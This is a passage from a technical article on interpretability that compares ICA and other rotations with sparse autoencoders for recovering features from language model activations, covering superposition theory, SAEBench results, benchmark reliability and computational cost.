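| Correlation of feature activity, rotated | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The recovery of explained variance is weak evidence that the two models have the same features. In the bracket model, the SAE also reconstructed random Gaussian noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, as long as the noise had the same mean and covariance as the activations. A rotation that only lines up the directions of high variance could therefore restore most of the explained variance.

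Correlations of feature activity are a better test because they compare when each feature is active in the two models on the same text. They rise substantially after rotation, so the models share some structure beyond their variances. But in Pythia they remain well below 1, and only 15% to 51% of features reach a correlation of 0.5, depending on the layer. McCann acknowledges that a rotation doesn't account for all of the difference.

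McCann also found that SAEs trained separately on the different Pythia models had very similar decoder directions before any rotation. The average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93 at intermediate layers, whereas 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions would give only about 0.16. McCann concludes that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated axes. This is hard to explain, because rotating a space turns the directions for writing as well as those for reading. If the SAEs started from the same random weights, many decoder directions could match because they had stayed close to their starting points.

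ICA could provide a cleaner test because it needs no fitted rotation. One could run it separately on each of the nine Pythia models and correlate the component scores on the same tokens. Restarting ICA several times on each model would show how much of any mismatch comes from ICA's search and how much from differences between the models.

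## What a rotation cannot recover when features outnumber dimensions

A search cannot return more axes than the space has dimensions, even if it finds the same ones every time. At most d directions in a d-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, so a rotation of GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream has 768 axes. ICA's writing directions need not be at right angles in the original space, but they are the columns of an invertible matrix, so there are still at most 768.

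According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern version of this idea to early work on embeddings. Elhage and colleagues write the features' directions as the columns of a matrix W and define the features as being in superposition when WᵀW has no inverse. This is always true when there are more features than dimensions.

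The d axes of a rotation can represent 2d features if the features come in opposite pairs, with one feature at each end of an axis. Such pairs seem to be rare in word embeddings, since very few of Musil and Mareček's components were interpretable at both ends.

### Why extra directions are cheap

Directions that are almost at right angles are far more plentiful than exactly perpendicular ones, and their number can grow exponentially with the dimension. Qu, Zhai and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscapes for Overcomplete Representation Learning*, quote the Welch bound for m directions in d dimensions, by which at least one pair must have a cosine, ignoring its sign, of

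√( (m − d) / (d(m − 1)) )

or more. For 65,536 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, this is only 0.02, an angle of 88.8°.

Superposition causes interference, because a dot product with one feature's direction also includes a small contribution from every other active feature. If 20 other features are equally active and each has a cosine of either 0.02 or -0.02 with the first, at random, the interference is typically 9% of the first feature's strength. With 2,000 others active, it would be about as large as the feature itself. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

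Elhage and colleagues showed this with small networks that squeezed five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and rebuilt them through a ReLU. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important at right angles, much as PCA would. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

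*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, an active feature makes an inactive one appear slightly active. In simultaneous interference, two active features distort each other. If features are active independently, each with probability p, alternating interference grows in proportion to p and simultaneous interference in proportion to p², so simultaneous interference becomes negligible for rare features. It never occurs between mutually exclusive features, such as two different phrases ending at the same token.

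### Three features in a plane

Suppose three mutually exclusive features lie in a plane, with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°. Exactly one is active at a time, with strength 1, and all three are equally likely. Elhage and colleagues argue that this triangle is the best way to store three equally important, equally sparse features in two dimensions. The data consist of just three points:

| Active feature | Scores on axes at 0° and 90° | Scores on axes at 45° and 135° | Code with three directions |
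|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 120° | −0.5, 0.87 | 0.26, 0.97 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 240° | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.97, −0.26 | 0, 0, 1 |

The last column uses a dictionary with one direction per feature. This describes each point with a single positive number, which no pair of axes can do.

PCA cannot distinguish between axes, because the variance is ½ in every direction. If a feature direction makes an angle θ with an axis, the fourth power of its projection is cos⁴θ = 3/8 + ½ cos 2θ + ⅛ cos 4θ. The cosine terms cancel when summed over three directions 120° apart, so the fourth powers sum to 3 × 3/8 = 9/8 on every axis. The varimax criterion and the kurtosis are therefore also the same at all angles.

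Kurtosis can even be high at every angle. If each feature is active on 1% of tokens and the vector is otherwise zero, the excess kurtosis is 47 along every axis in the plane. Any axis would look like a promising component, including those that mix all three features.

Unlike fourth powers, some contrast functions do vary with the angle here. With one feature always active, the average log-cosh of the whitened points varies, but only between 0.410 and 0.414. The sum of third powers is 0.75 along each of the three feature directions and lower everywhere else, so a search for one direction at a time could find all three features. But a rotation's two perpendicular axes can't both follow features that are 120° apart. Fourth powers fail to distinguish angles only in symmetrical arrangements like this one, whereas the limit on the number of axes applies to every rotation.

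### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder drops that limit. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simple version with an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σᵢ |cᵢ|

Each row of M is one direction in the dictionary, and there can be more rows than dimensions. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation x with every direction, adds a learned offset b and sets negative results to zero. The decoder sums the directions, weighted by the entries of c. Many later SAEs learn separate matrices for the encoder and decoder, so a feature's encoder and decoder directions can differ.

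Let the rows of M be the three directions in the plane, with b = 0. The point at 0° has dot products of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 with them. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving the code (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns the original point. Without ReLU, the decoder would return a vector 1.5 times as long as the original, because the two negative entries would also contribute.

The reconstruction term in the loss makes the dictionary reproduce the data, but it doesn't determine which directions to use. Four directions at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° also rebuild every point exactly, and the freedom of rotation remains, because turning all four by the same angle works just as well.

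The sparsity term removes it, because the entries of c add up to 1 for each point with the three feature directions but to an average of at least 1.24 with the four perpendicular ones. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of each row of M, since otherwise the network could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the entries of c.

The penalty always makes the reconstruction slightly too weak. When one feature of strength 1 is active and the code gives it the value c, the loss is (1 − c)² + αc, which is smallest at c = 1 − α/2. A larger α gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions. TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty, avoid this shrinkage but still discard all but the largest entries. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a reconstruction contains strictly less information than the original activation. A full rotation loses no information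 because it can be inverted.

### Sparse coding, fourth powers and ICA

SAEs are a fast approximation to sparse coding, which represents each vector as x = Az, where the columns of A are the dictionary's directions and the code z is mostly zeros. Faruqui and colleagues used a form of sparse coding to produce their word vectors with 3,000 entries.

When the dictionary A is square and orthogonal, sparse coding is a rotation problem. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a vector of fixed length has the largest sum of fourth powers when it has only one non-zero entry. One can therefore find the dictionary by choosing the rotation that maximises the sum of all the fourth powers, which is the quartimax criterion of the 1950s. If the entries of the code are independent and sparse, this is also ICA with kurtosis as the contrast.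 *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ⁴-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that, with enough data of this kind, the rotations that maximise the sum are very close to the true dictionary, apart from order and sign. The paper's algorithm repeatedly cubes the scores, multiplies them by the data and takes the nearest orthogonal matrix. This update is almost the same as FastICA's.

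With more directions than dimensions, sparse coding, fourth-power maximisation and ICA are no longer the same problem.

**Sparse coding** still applies when features outnumber dimensions, but the code is no longer simply Aᵀx, as it is in the square case. Many codes give the same x, and finding the sparsest is NP-hard in the worst case, though efficient methods work when the dictionary directions are nearly perpendicular. A standard method starts from a code of zeros, then repeatedly computes the reconstruction error, adds the error's dot products with the dictionary directions to the code, and shrinks the result towards zero. If the code must be non-negative, the first round has the same form as the encoder above, a matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU.

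Stopping after one round can give the wrong activations when features overlap. If the features at 0° and 120° are both active, the encoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which reconstructs the vector at only half its length. A second round (without shrinkage) gives (0.75, 0.75, 0), and further rounds approach the correct code, (1, 1, 0). The extra rounds adjust each feature's activation to account for its overlap with the others, but they make sparse coding slower than an SAE.

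For images of handwritten digits, Buchanan and colleagues got much sparser codes from an overcomplete dictionary than from an orthogonal one. The overcomplete dictionary's entries looked like pieces of pen strokes.

Fourth-power maximisation can still work if it finds one direction at a time and doesn't require the directions to be perpendicular. Qu and colleagues prove, under strict conditions, that every local maximum then lies close to a true dictionary direction. The directions must be evenly spread, no two may have a cosine above 1/40 in absolute value, and there must be fewer than three times as many directions as dimensions. The proof also requires a number of samples that grows with the sixth power of the dimension. The guarantee doesn't cover the three features in the plane because their cosines are −½, although they are evenly spread and few enough. Dictionaries for language models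 usually have too many directions to meet the conditions.

**Overcomplete ICA** cannot recover the sources by inverting the mixing matrix A, because A has more columns than rows. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* explains that A may still be recoverable when the sources are not. If no source is Gaussian, the distribution of x determines A whenever no two columns are parallel. If one source is Gaussian, the distribution still determines almost every A with up to d(d − 1)/2 sources, or 294,528 for d = 768. The data can therefore determine more directions than the d axes a rotation provides. Even when A is known, recovering the sources requires another assumption, such as sparsity. In the three-feature example, such an assumption is needed to choose between the codes (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1), which produce the same point.

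The theorem also assumes independence and doesn't provide a simple algorithm. In ordinary ICA, the axes are perpendicular, so two of them can't converge on the same feature. An overcomplete version needs a penalty to keep them apart, commonly the sum of squared cosines between directions. *Learning overcomplete, low coherence dictionaries with linear inference* (Livezey, Bujan and Sommer, 2016) shows that this penalty can fail to prevent duplicates. For two perpendicular pairs of directions in a plane, the penalty is the same whatever the angle between the pairs, even when the pairs coincide and the dictionary holds every direction twice. The paper proposes using fourth powers of the cosines, which makes the penalty highest for duplicates and lowest when the pairs are 45° apart.

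### Counting features

These arguments matter for language models only if the models store more features than they have dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites SAEs as direct evidence that they do, because researchers used them to extract millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, which has far fewer dimensions.

The number of latents (entries in the hidden layer) in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is weaker evidence of the number of features than it seems, because researchers choose how many latents to use. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs on points around a circle, which is a single feature that needs two dimensions. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided the circle into one arc per latent, and using more latents slightly reduced the loss. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic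 Interpretability* (2026) similarly argues that the usual training objective favours extra directions inside a multidimensional feature over a simple set of axes for it. Millions of latents might therefore represent many fewer features. A rotation could give the circle its own two-dimensional subspace, although no pair of axes within that subspace would be special.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) gives evidence of superposition that doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In its toy model, strong superposition makes the loss fall in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, and real language models follow the predicted pattern. This evidence is indirect, because something else could produce the same scaling. Together with the interpretable latents that SAEs find, though, it makes some superposition likely. The number of features remains unclear.

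### Features that are rarely off

An SAE also depends on the assumption that each feature is a single direction that is inactive on most tokens and never negative when active. Ruling out negative values matters in the three-feature example because the features at 0° and 120° add up to the opposite of the feature at 240°. If negative entries were allowed, the wrong code, (0, 0, −1), would have a lower sparsity penalty than the correct code, (1, 1, 0).

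Some latents don't fit this description. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. To test whether these dense latents were an accident of SAE training, they removed the subspace the latents spanned from the layer 25 activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents had no such effect. The dense signals therefore come from the language model's activations.

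Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Most of those active on more than 30% of tokens have such a partner. A rotation describes this part of the activations more simply than an SAE does, because one signed axis covers both directions, while an SAE needs a separate latent for each.

A rotation also has enough dimensions for the dense latents. Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents in layer 25 that raise or lower the probability of next tokens starting with a particular letter. These made up 20% of the layer's dense latents, so there are only about 105 in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Other dense latents track the position in a sentence or paragraph, distinguish content words from function words, or affect how certain the model is about its next token. One pair closely follows the first principal component.

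Even when the features fit within the available dimensions, a rotation may not find the right axes. Varimax, for instance, tends to rotate away from on-or-off features that are active on about 21% to 79% of tokens. Sun and colleagues warn of a similar problem with SAEs, whose dense latents may span the right subspace without matching the model's own features, because features that are active together can be rebuilt from many different mixtures. They explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy combinations of sparse features.

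A few dense latents may have no fixed meaning for varimax or ICA to find. One pair of opposite latents in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the activations towards one end or the other and asked a language model which end's examples were more like the resulting text. For this pair, the answer was "unclear" in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 71% when they came from other texts. The direction may track which of the current topics is active. If so, a list of its top tokens across many documents would be misleading.

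### How close to perpendicular are the features?

If a model's features were nearly perpendicular, each could have its own axis in some rotation, but no single rotation could include them all. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) tested how much overlap a model needs in *Superposition Without Interference?*. They took an SAE with 65,536 features for the middle of Gemma 2 2B and trained it further on mathematics problems, with a penalty on the squared dot products between decoder directions. They then fixed the decoder, inserted the SAE into the model so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the model with the SAE in place.

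The directions overlapped most without the penalty, and Miller and colleagues conclude that features don't become orthogonal on their own. Stronger penalties reduced the overlap without significantly changing accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Swapping one feature for another also had fewer side effects. For example, when the researchers replaced the feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman instead and still solved the problem.

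The experiment shows that Gemma can do this kind of mathematics with less overlap between its features, but it doesn't show that the original model's features were nearly perpendicular. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that features with related meanings tend to have related directions. Making them perpendicular could therefore discard information about how concepts are connected, though that information may not be necessary for school mathematics.

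Near-orthogonality doesn't let a rotation recover the dictionary either. With 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the average squared cosine between two directions can't be lower than 0.00042, and random directions already average 0.00043. Even the most orthogonal dictionary possible would be barely more orthogonal than a random one, and would still have 28 times as many directions as a rotation has axes.

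A rotation might work better when fitted to a narrower range of text. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store two groups of ten features in ten dimensions, with all the features in a group active together. The 20 features were in superposition, but those within each group were almost perpendicular. If language models arrange their features the same way, a rotation fitted to text on one subject could recover that subject's features, even though no single rotation could recover the features for all subjects.

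## Rotations and sparse autoencoders compared on the same tests

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70M and compared them with four other sets of directions: principal components, ICA components, random directions and the raw coordinates. Many researchers regard ICA as a weaker alternative to SAEs because of this comparison.

### Interpretability scores

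The researchers compared the five sets of directions by automated interpretability score. They recorded each feature's activations on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each. They gave GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the strongest activations, and it wrote a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the activation at every token of ten other fragments, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Scores varied a lot even among SAE features. The first five in layer 1 ranged from −0.11 for "actions performed by a subject or object" to 0.57 for a feature that mostly responded to the number 5.

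With 150 features from each method, SAEs scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but ICA was about as good as SAEs in layer 4, and SAEs had almost no advantage in the last layer. ICA was the best of the four alternatives, and the raw coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions.

Cunningham and colleagues checked two ways the test might have favoured SAEs. Mixing strong and random fragments makes it fairly easy to guess where a feature is active, so they also scored the features on random fragments alone. All scores fell, but SAEs still scored higher, especially in early layers. SAE features also have a threshold and are zero on most tokens, whereas an ICA component always has some value, so they tried versions of PCA and ICA that kept only the strongest few components for each token, as many as an SAE would use. This change accounted for only a small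 part of the gap.

The SAEs' lead also didn't depend on having more features than dimensions, since dictionaries with fewer features than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. Superposition, the main theoretical reason to prefer SAEs to rotations, therefore doesn't explain why individual SAE features were easier to describe. Larger dictionaries reproduced more of the activations, with features of similar quality.

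A feature's kurtosis only weakly predicted its interpretability score. The paper reports the correlation as 0.24 in its text but 0.15 in its table. Even the higher figure would account for only about 6% of the variation in scores.

Cunningham and colleagues also fitted ICA to less data than the SAEs, about 4 million activations compared with 5 to 50 million, because ICA converged slowly. But the lack of data probably wasn't the main problem, since Liu and Han later found readable components in larger spaces with one million activations. They blame the convergence problems of the standard FastICA program, which the 2023 study used. Repeating the 2023 test with their improved fits would show how much of the gap was due to the software.

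### What each method leaves out

An SAE trades accuracy for sparse features. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between.) A full rotation would leave perplexity at 25 but would need all 512 values for every token.

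The comparison is fairer when both methods are allowed the same number of values per token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) compared SAEs with PCA this way, using 64 values. The SAEs reconstructed activations better than the first 64 principal components, and better than an adaptive choice of 64 components. No other rotation could reconstruct activations better than PCA from a fixed set of 64 axes, since PCA finds the best subspace of any given size. ICA might do better than PCA if it could use different axes for each token, but Delisle and Tan didn't test it.

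Across the models tested, the SAEs still left between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained. The share of total variance explained can be much higher, because in several models a few extremely large activations put almost all the variance along that component, which any reasonable method reproduces well. An SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

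Cunningham and colleagues also tested how precisely SAE features and principal components could locate the information a model uses for a task. Pythia-410M had to complete sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". They ran the model on a second version with a different name, then copied feature values from that run into the first until the model's predictions changed to match. This took fewer SAE features than principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so sparsity seems to matter. They left ICA out of this test too, although it had been the closest competitor on interpretability.

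### Two tests from SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) assembled eight tests and applied them to more than 200 SAEs. Its baseline from classical statistics was PCA, fitted to 200 million activations. SAEs scored clearly higher on automated interpretability than principal components, neurons or raw coordinates.

SAEBench calculates this score differently from the 2023 study. A language model uses a feature's description to predict which of 14 passages activate the feature. Ten of the passages are random, so a model that always answered "no" would score about 0.71 if none of those ten activated the feature. Scores of 0.8 or 0.9 are only about 0.1 to 0.2 above that baseline.

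Liu and Han used two of the other tests to compare ICA with SAEs. The first, sparse probing, measures whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept:

1. Run the language model on labelled texts, such as short biographies of people in different professions.
2. Average each feature's activation over all the tokens of a text.
3. Rank the features by the difference between their average values for texts with and without the label.
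4. Train a simple classifier on the top k features and measure its accuracy on new texts.

The 35 tasks include recognising professions, human languages, programming languages, news topics and the sentiment of reviews. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, classifiers that used raw coordinates reached an accuracy of 0.65, well below the accuracy of classifiers that used any of the SAEs. The SAEs' lead over PCA grew substantially as k increased from 1 to 5.

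The second test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), measures whether one can remove a concept without damaging others. It starts with a separate classifier, or probe, for each class, such as dentists, architects and accountants. For each class it sets the N most relevant features to zero, rebuilds the activations and measures all the probes again:

TPP = (average accuracy lost by the target class's probe) − (average accuracy lost by the other probes)

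If removing ten features lowers the dentist probe's accuracy from 95% to 70% and the other probes' accuracy from 95% to 93%, the score is 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23. A low score can mean either that the removal barely affected the probe for the targeted concept or that it lowered the accuracy of the other probes as well.

### How ICA performed

SAE features are never negative, but ICA components can be, so Liu and Han split each component's score s into two features, max(s, 0) and max(−s, 0). Sparse probing averages scores across tokens, so without the split, a component that scored 5 on one token and −5 on another would average to zero, as if it had never been active. Splitting doubles the number of features, from 768 to 1,536 for GPT-2. Liu and Han split the PCA components in the same way.

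The tests covered two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. In sparse probing, ICA was close to the public SAEs in all three models. It consistently beat PCA and ITDA, a method that builds a dictionary with little training.

Liu and Han also tested Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma. These SAEs learn nested dictionaries, so the first part of a dictionary can serve as a smaller dictionary. The small versions scored below ICA, so having few features is not enough to do well in sparse probing.

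In TPP, ICA beat the public SAEs in all three models when N was small or moderate. Removing a few components damaged the target probe and had little effect on the others. With larger N, the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook ICA. Liu and Han attribute this to the small size of the ICA basis. Removing 500 features eliminates about a third of GPT-2's 1,536 half-components, but only 3% of an SAE with 16,384 features, so damage to other concepts is hard to avoid with ICA.

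### Other explanations for ICA's results

ICA's lead over PCA in sparse probing might come partly from scale. The test ranks features by the raw difference between their averages in the two classes, which favours features with large values. Suppose one principal component has a standard deviation of 10 and class averages that are 2 apart, while another has a standard deviation of 1 and class averages that are 1.5 apart. The test would rank the first higher, even though the second separates the classes much better. ICA avoids this problem because whitening gives all its components a variance of 1. SAEBench's own PCA baseline keeps the original scale. If Liu and Han's baseline does too, the comparison is unfair to PCA. An easy check would be to rescale the principal components to a variance of 1 and repeat the test.

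Whitening may also help in other ways. Delisle and Tan cite work by Saraswatula and Klindt in which whitening the activations improved SAEs' sparse probing results but made their reconstructions worse. Some of ICA's success could therefore come from whitening, which SAEs could also adopt.

There are more serious problems with the TPP comparison, because Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that the test favours methods like ICA regardless of how good their axes are:

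- TPP scores get worse as SAEs get larger, perhaps because a large dictionary splits a concept among many features. ICA has far fewer features than the public SAEs.
- SAEs with more than 400 active features per token do unusually well on TPP, although researchers normally use 20 to 200. With ICA, one half of almost every component is active on every token.
- SAEBench normally adds an SAE's reconstruction error back after removing features, and this error may still contain information about the target class. A full set of ICA components has no reconstruction error.

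PCA shares all three advantages, so it would have been a good control, but Liu and Han compared ICA only with public SAEs in this test. They left out PCA, ITDA and the small Matryoshka dictionaries, so we can't tell whether ICA did well because its axes are meaningful or because it has a small number of dense features.

### How reliable the tests are

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench itself. To measure noise, he ran each test five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. The last column shows how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable:

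| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, 1 feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 features removed | 0.345 | 0.039 |

With 50 features removed, two TPP scores have to differ by almost as much as the average score for the difference to exceed the noise. Liu and Han averaged over two layers and two datasets, which should reduce the noise somewhat.

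TPP has other problems besides noise. When at least 50 features were removed, every SAE Chanin tested scored lower as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. He also built artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 SAEs on them to measure how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. With ten features removed, the correlation between this match and the TPP score was −0.03. It rose to 0.60 with 500 features removed, but was even higher (0.71) for concepts the SAEs were too small to learn. Chanin recommends not using TPP at all.

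ICA's clearest win over SAEs is therefore on TPP, a test that seems to measure very little, particularly when only a few features are removed. Liu and Han cite Chanin's audit and say that TPP should not be interpreted on its own. Chanin tested only SAEs, so TPP may still detect large differences between methods even though it can't rank similar SAEs, but nobody has shown this.

Sparse probing did better in the audit. Its scores correlated with the true match at between 0.49 and 0.76 for single features that the SAEs could have learned. It is less informative when classifiers can use many features. With 16, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although their average match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two methods can therefore get similar scores even if one has recovered the features much better. The newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead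 of five, was the most reliable test in the audit and would be a natural next test for ICA.

A more general worry is that good scores may not require meaningful features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained SAEs with baselines that, in Chanin's description, use random features:

| Test | Random baselines | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
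| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In a separate experiment on artificial data, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

If random baselines can come within 0.03 of a trained SAE, then matching SAEs in sparse probing is a modest result for ICA, though not a trivial one, since PCA and ITDA both scored lower than ICA. Liu and Han used random directions only when comparing kurtosis, so we don't know how much better ICA would do than random directions on SAEBench.

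The range of models is also narrow, and the largest have about two billion parameters. Six layers in total are too few to show how the comparison changes with depth, which made a large difference in the 2023 study. No independent replication seems to have appeared since June 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field from November 2026, accepts that ICA can perform about as well as SAEs, but leaves open whether it is just a baseline or a method with a lot of room for improvement.

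### Both methods against plain probes

Sparse probing measures how concentrated a concept is, not whether the features are useful. Someone who only wants to detect a concept can train a classifier on the raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features improve on this, using 113 datasets and mainly Gemma 2 9B. They expected SAEs to help most when training examples were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the test examples.

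To imitate a real user, the researchers chose whichever of several methods did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test result. Including them didn't help when data were scarce or unbalanced, either. For mislabelled data, and for test examples unlike the training ones, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did no better.

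A readable feature can mislead by responding to particular words rather than the idea they express. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the score dropped to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

Some apparent advantages of SAEs disappeared when the baselines improved. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's highest value over the whole text raised the share to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When the baselines could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

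SAE features did have one success, on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the original labels. On those sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the corrected labels more often than logistic regression did, although both had helped reveal the labeling problem.

The study didn't include ICA, but ICA has even less room to improve an ordinary linear probe. Centring, whitening and rotation are all linear, so a linear classifier with access to every component can draw the same boundaries as one trained on the original activations. ICA could help only by making it easier to choose a few relevant components, or through nonlinear steps such as splitting components by sign. The case for either method is therefore stronger for exploring what a model represents than for detecting a concept that is already labelled.

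### Do they find the same directions?

For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE feature whose decoder direction was closest, ignoring sign. Most components had a moderately similar counterpart, and this was true at every depth. The 50 components per model that annotators had labelled give an idea of the range:

| Cosine with the nearest SAE feature | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
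| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

Some similarity would occur by chance, because each component's match is the closest of thousands of features. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.09, so the lowest values are no better than chance, while the medians are far above it. Still, a cosine of 0.43 is an angle of about 65°. Paulo and Belrose required a cosine of at least 0.7 to count two SAE features as the same, and none of the Qwen components in the sample would meet that threshold.

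A moderate cosine could mean that a component combines several SAE features. For example, an equal mixture of five orthogonal features would have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each. Nobody has tested this, but an easy test would be to check whether a few SAE directions can reconstruct each ICA direction.

Liu and Han also took the components with the lowest, median and highest cosine in each model, found the token in context that activated each one most strongly, and checked whether the nearest SAE feature was active there too. The nearest feature was inactive in all three of the lowest cases and active in the other six. In two of the median cases, it was the strongest SAE feature at that token. Similar directions therefore tend to respond to similar text, at least in these nine examples.

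Close matches between components and SAE features can help correct labels. One Gemma component responded to stories centred on women, while its nearest SAE feature was publicly labelled as being about affirmation and encouragement. The SAE feature's activation was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who was passionate about books, travel and beauty. It fell to 77.0 when the sentence was about a man, and to 40.75 when the man's interests were changed to cars, football and video games. The feature seems to track stereotypically female descriptions more than encouragement.

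Liu and Han also plotted the strongest ICA component and the strongest SAE feature at each token of the sentence about a bank that they had used to follow GPT-2's "financial" component. Most of the SAE features peaked at one word or a short phrase, whereas several ICA components rose and fell more gradually across related words.

The way the features were chosen may exaggerate this difference. An SAE feature for finance that was the second strongest at every word about money would never appear in the plot, because a more specific feature would always be stronger. SAEs also set weak activations to exactly zero, whereas ICA leaves them visible. A better test would measure how long each feature stays active across many texts, including features that are never the strongest.

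### What each method costs

Liu and Han's main argument for ICA is that it takes fewer resources than training SAEs. Their comparison is Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of hundreds of SAEs for Gemma 2, with tens of millions of features in total. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, the saved activations took up about 20 pebibytes, and the whole project used more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. An ICA fit uses one million activations per layer, which for Gemma 2 2B take up about 9 gigabytes per layer at 32-bit precision.

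ICA uses at least 4,000 times less data per layer than Gemma Scope, but Gemma Scope is an extreme comparison. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens, and many of the test scores were close to their final level after 50 million. Compared with a modest SAE, ICA uses roughly 50 times less data. Small SAEs can also be quick to train. Cunningham and colleagues trained each of theirs in less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

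The number of tokens matters because collecting activations requires running the language model on each one. A model with two billion parameters needs roughly 4 billion operations per token, about nine times as many as training a 16,384-feature SAE on that token. But one run can supply activations for every layer, so this computation matters less when fitting many layers at once.

ICA also needs less storage and less labeling work than an SAE. For a layer of Gemma 2 2B, ICA's reading and writing matrices contain at most 10.6 million numbers, compared with about 75 million for an SAE with 16,384 features. ICA also gives at most 2,304 components to inspect, each with two ends.

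Most of these savings disappear if a model already has public SAEs, because users can download one instead of training it. ICA is more attractive for a new model, an unusual layer or a specialised collection of texts. Even then, it should be compared with a small SAE trained on the same million activations, which Liu and Han's comparison doesn't include.
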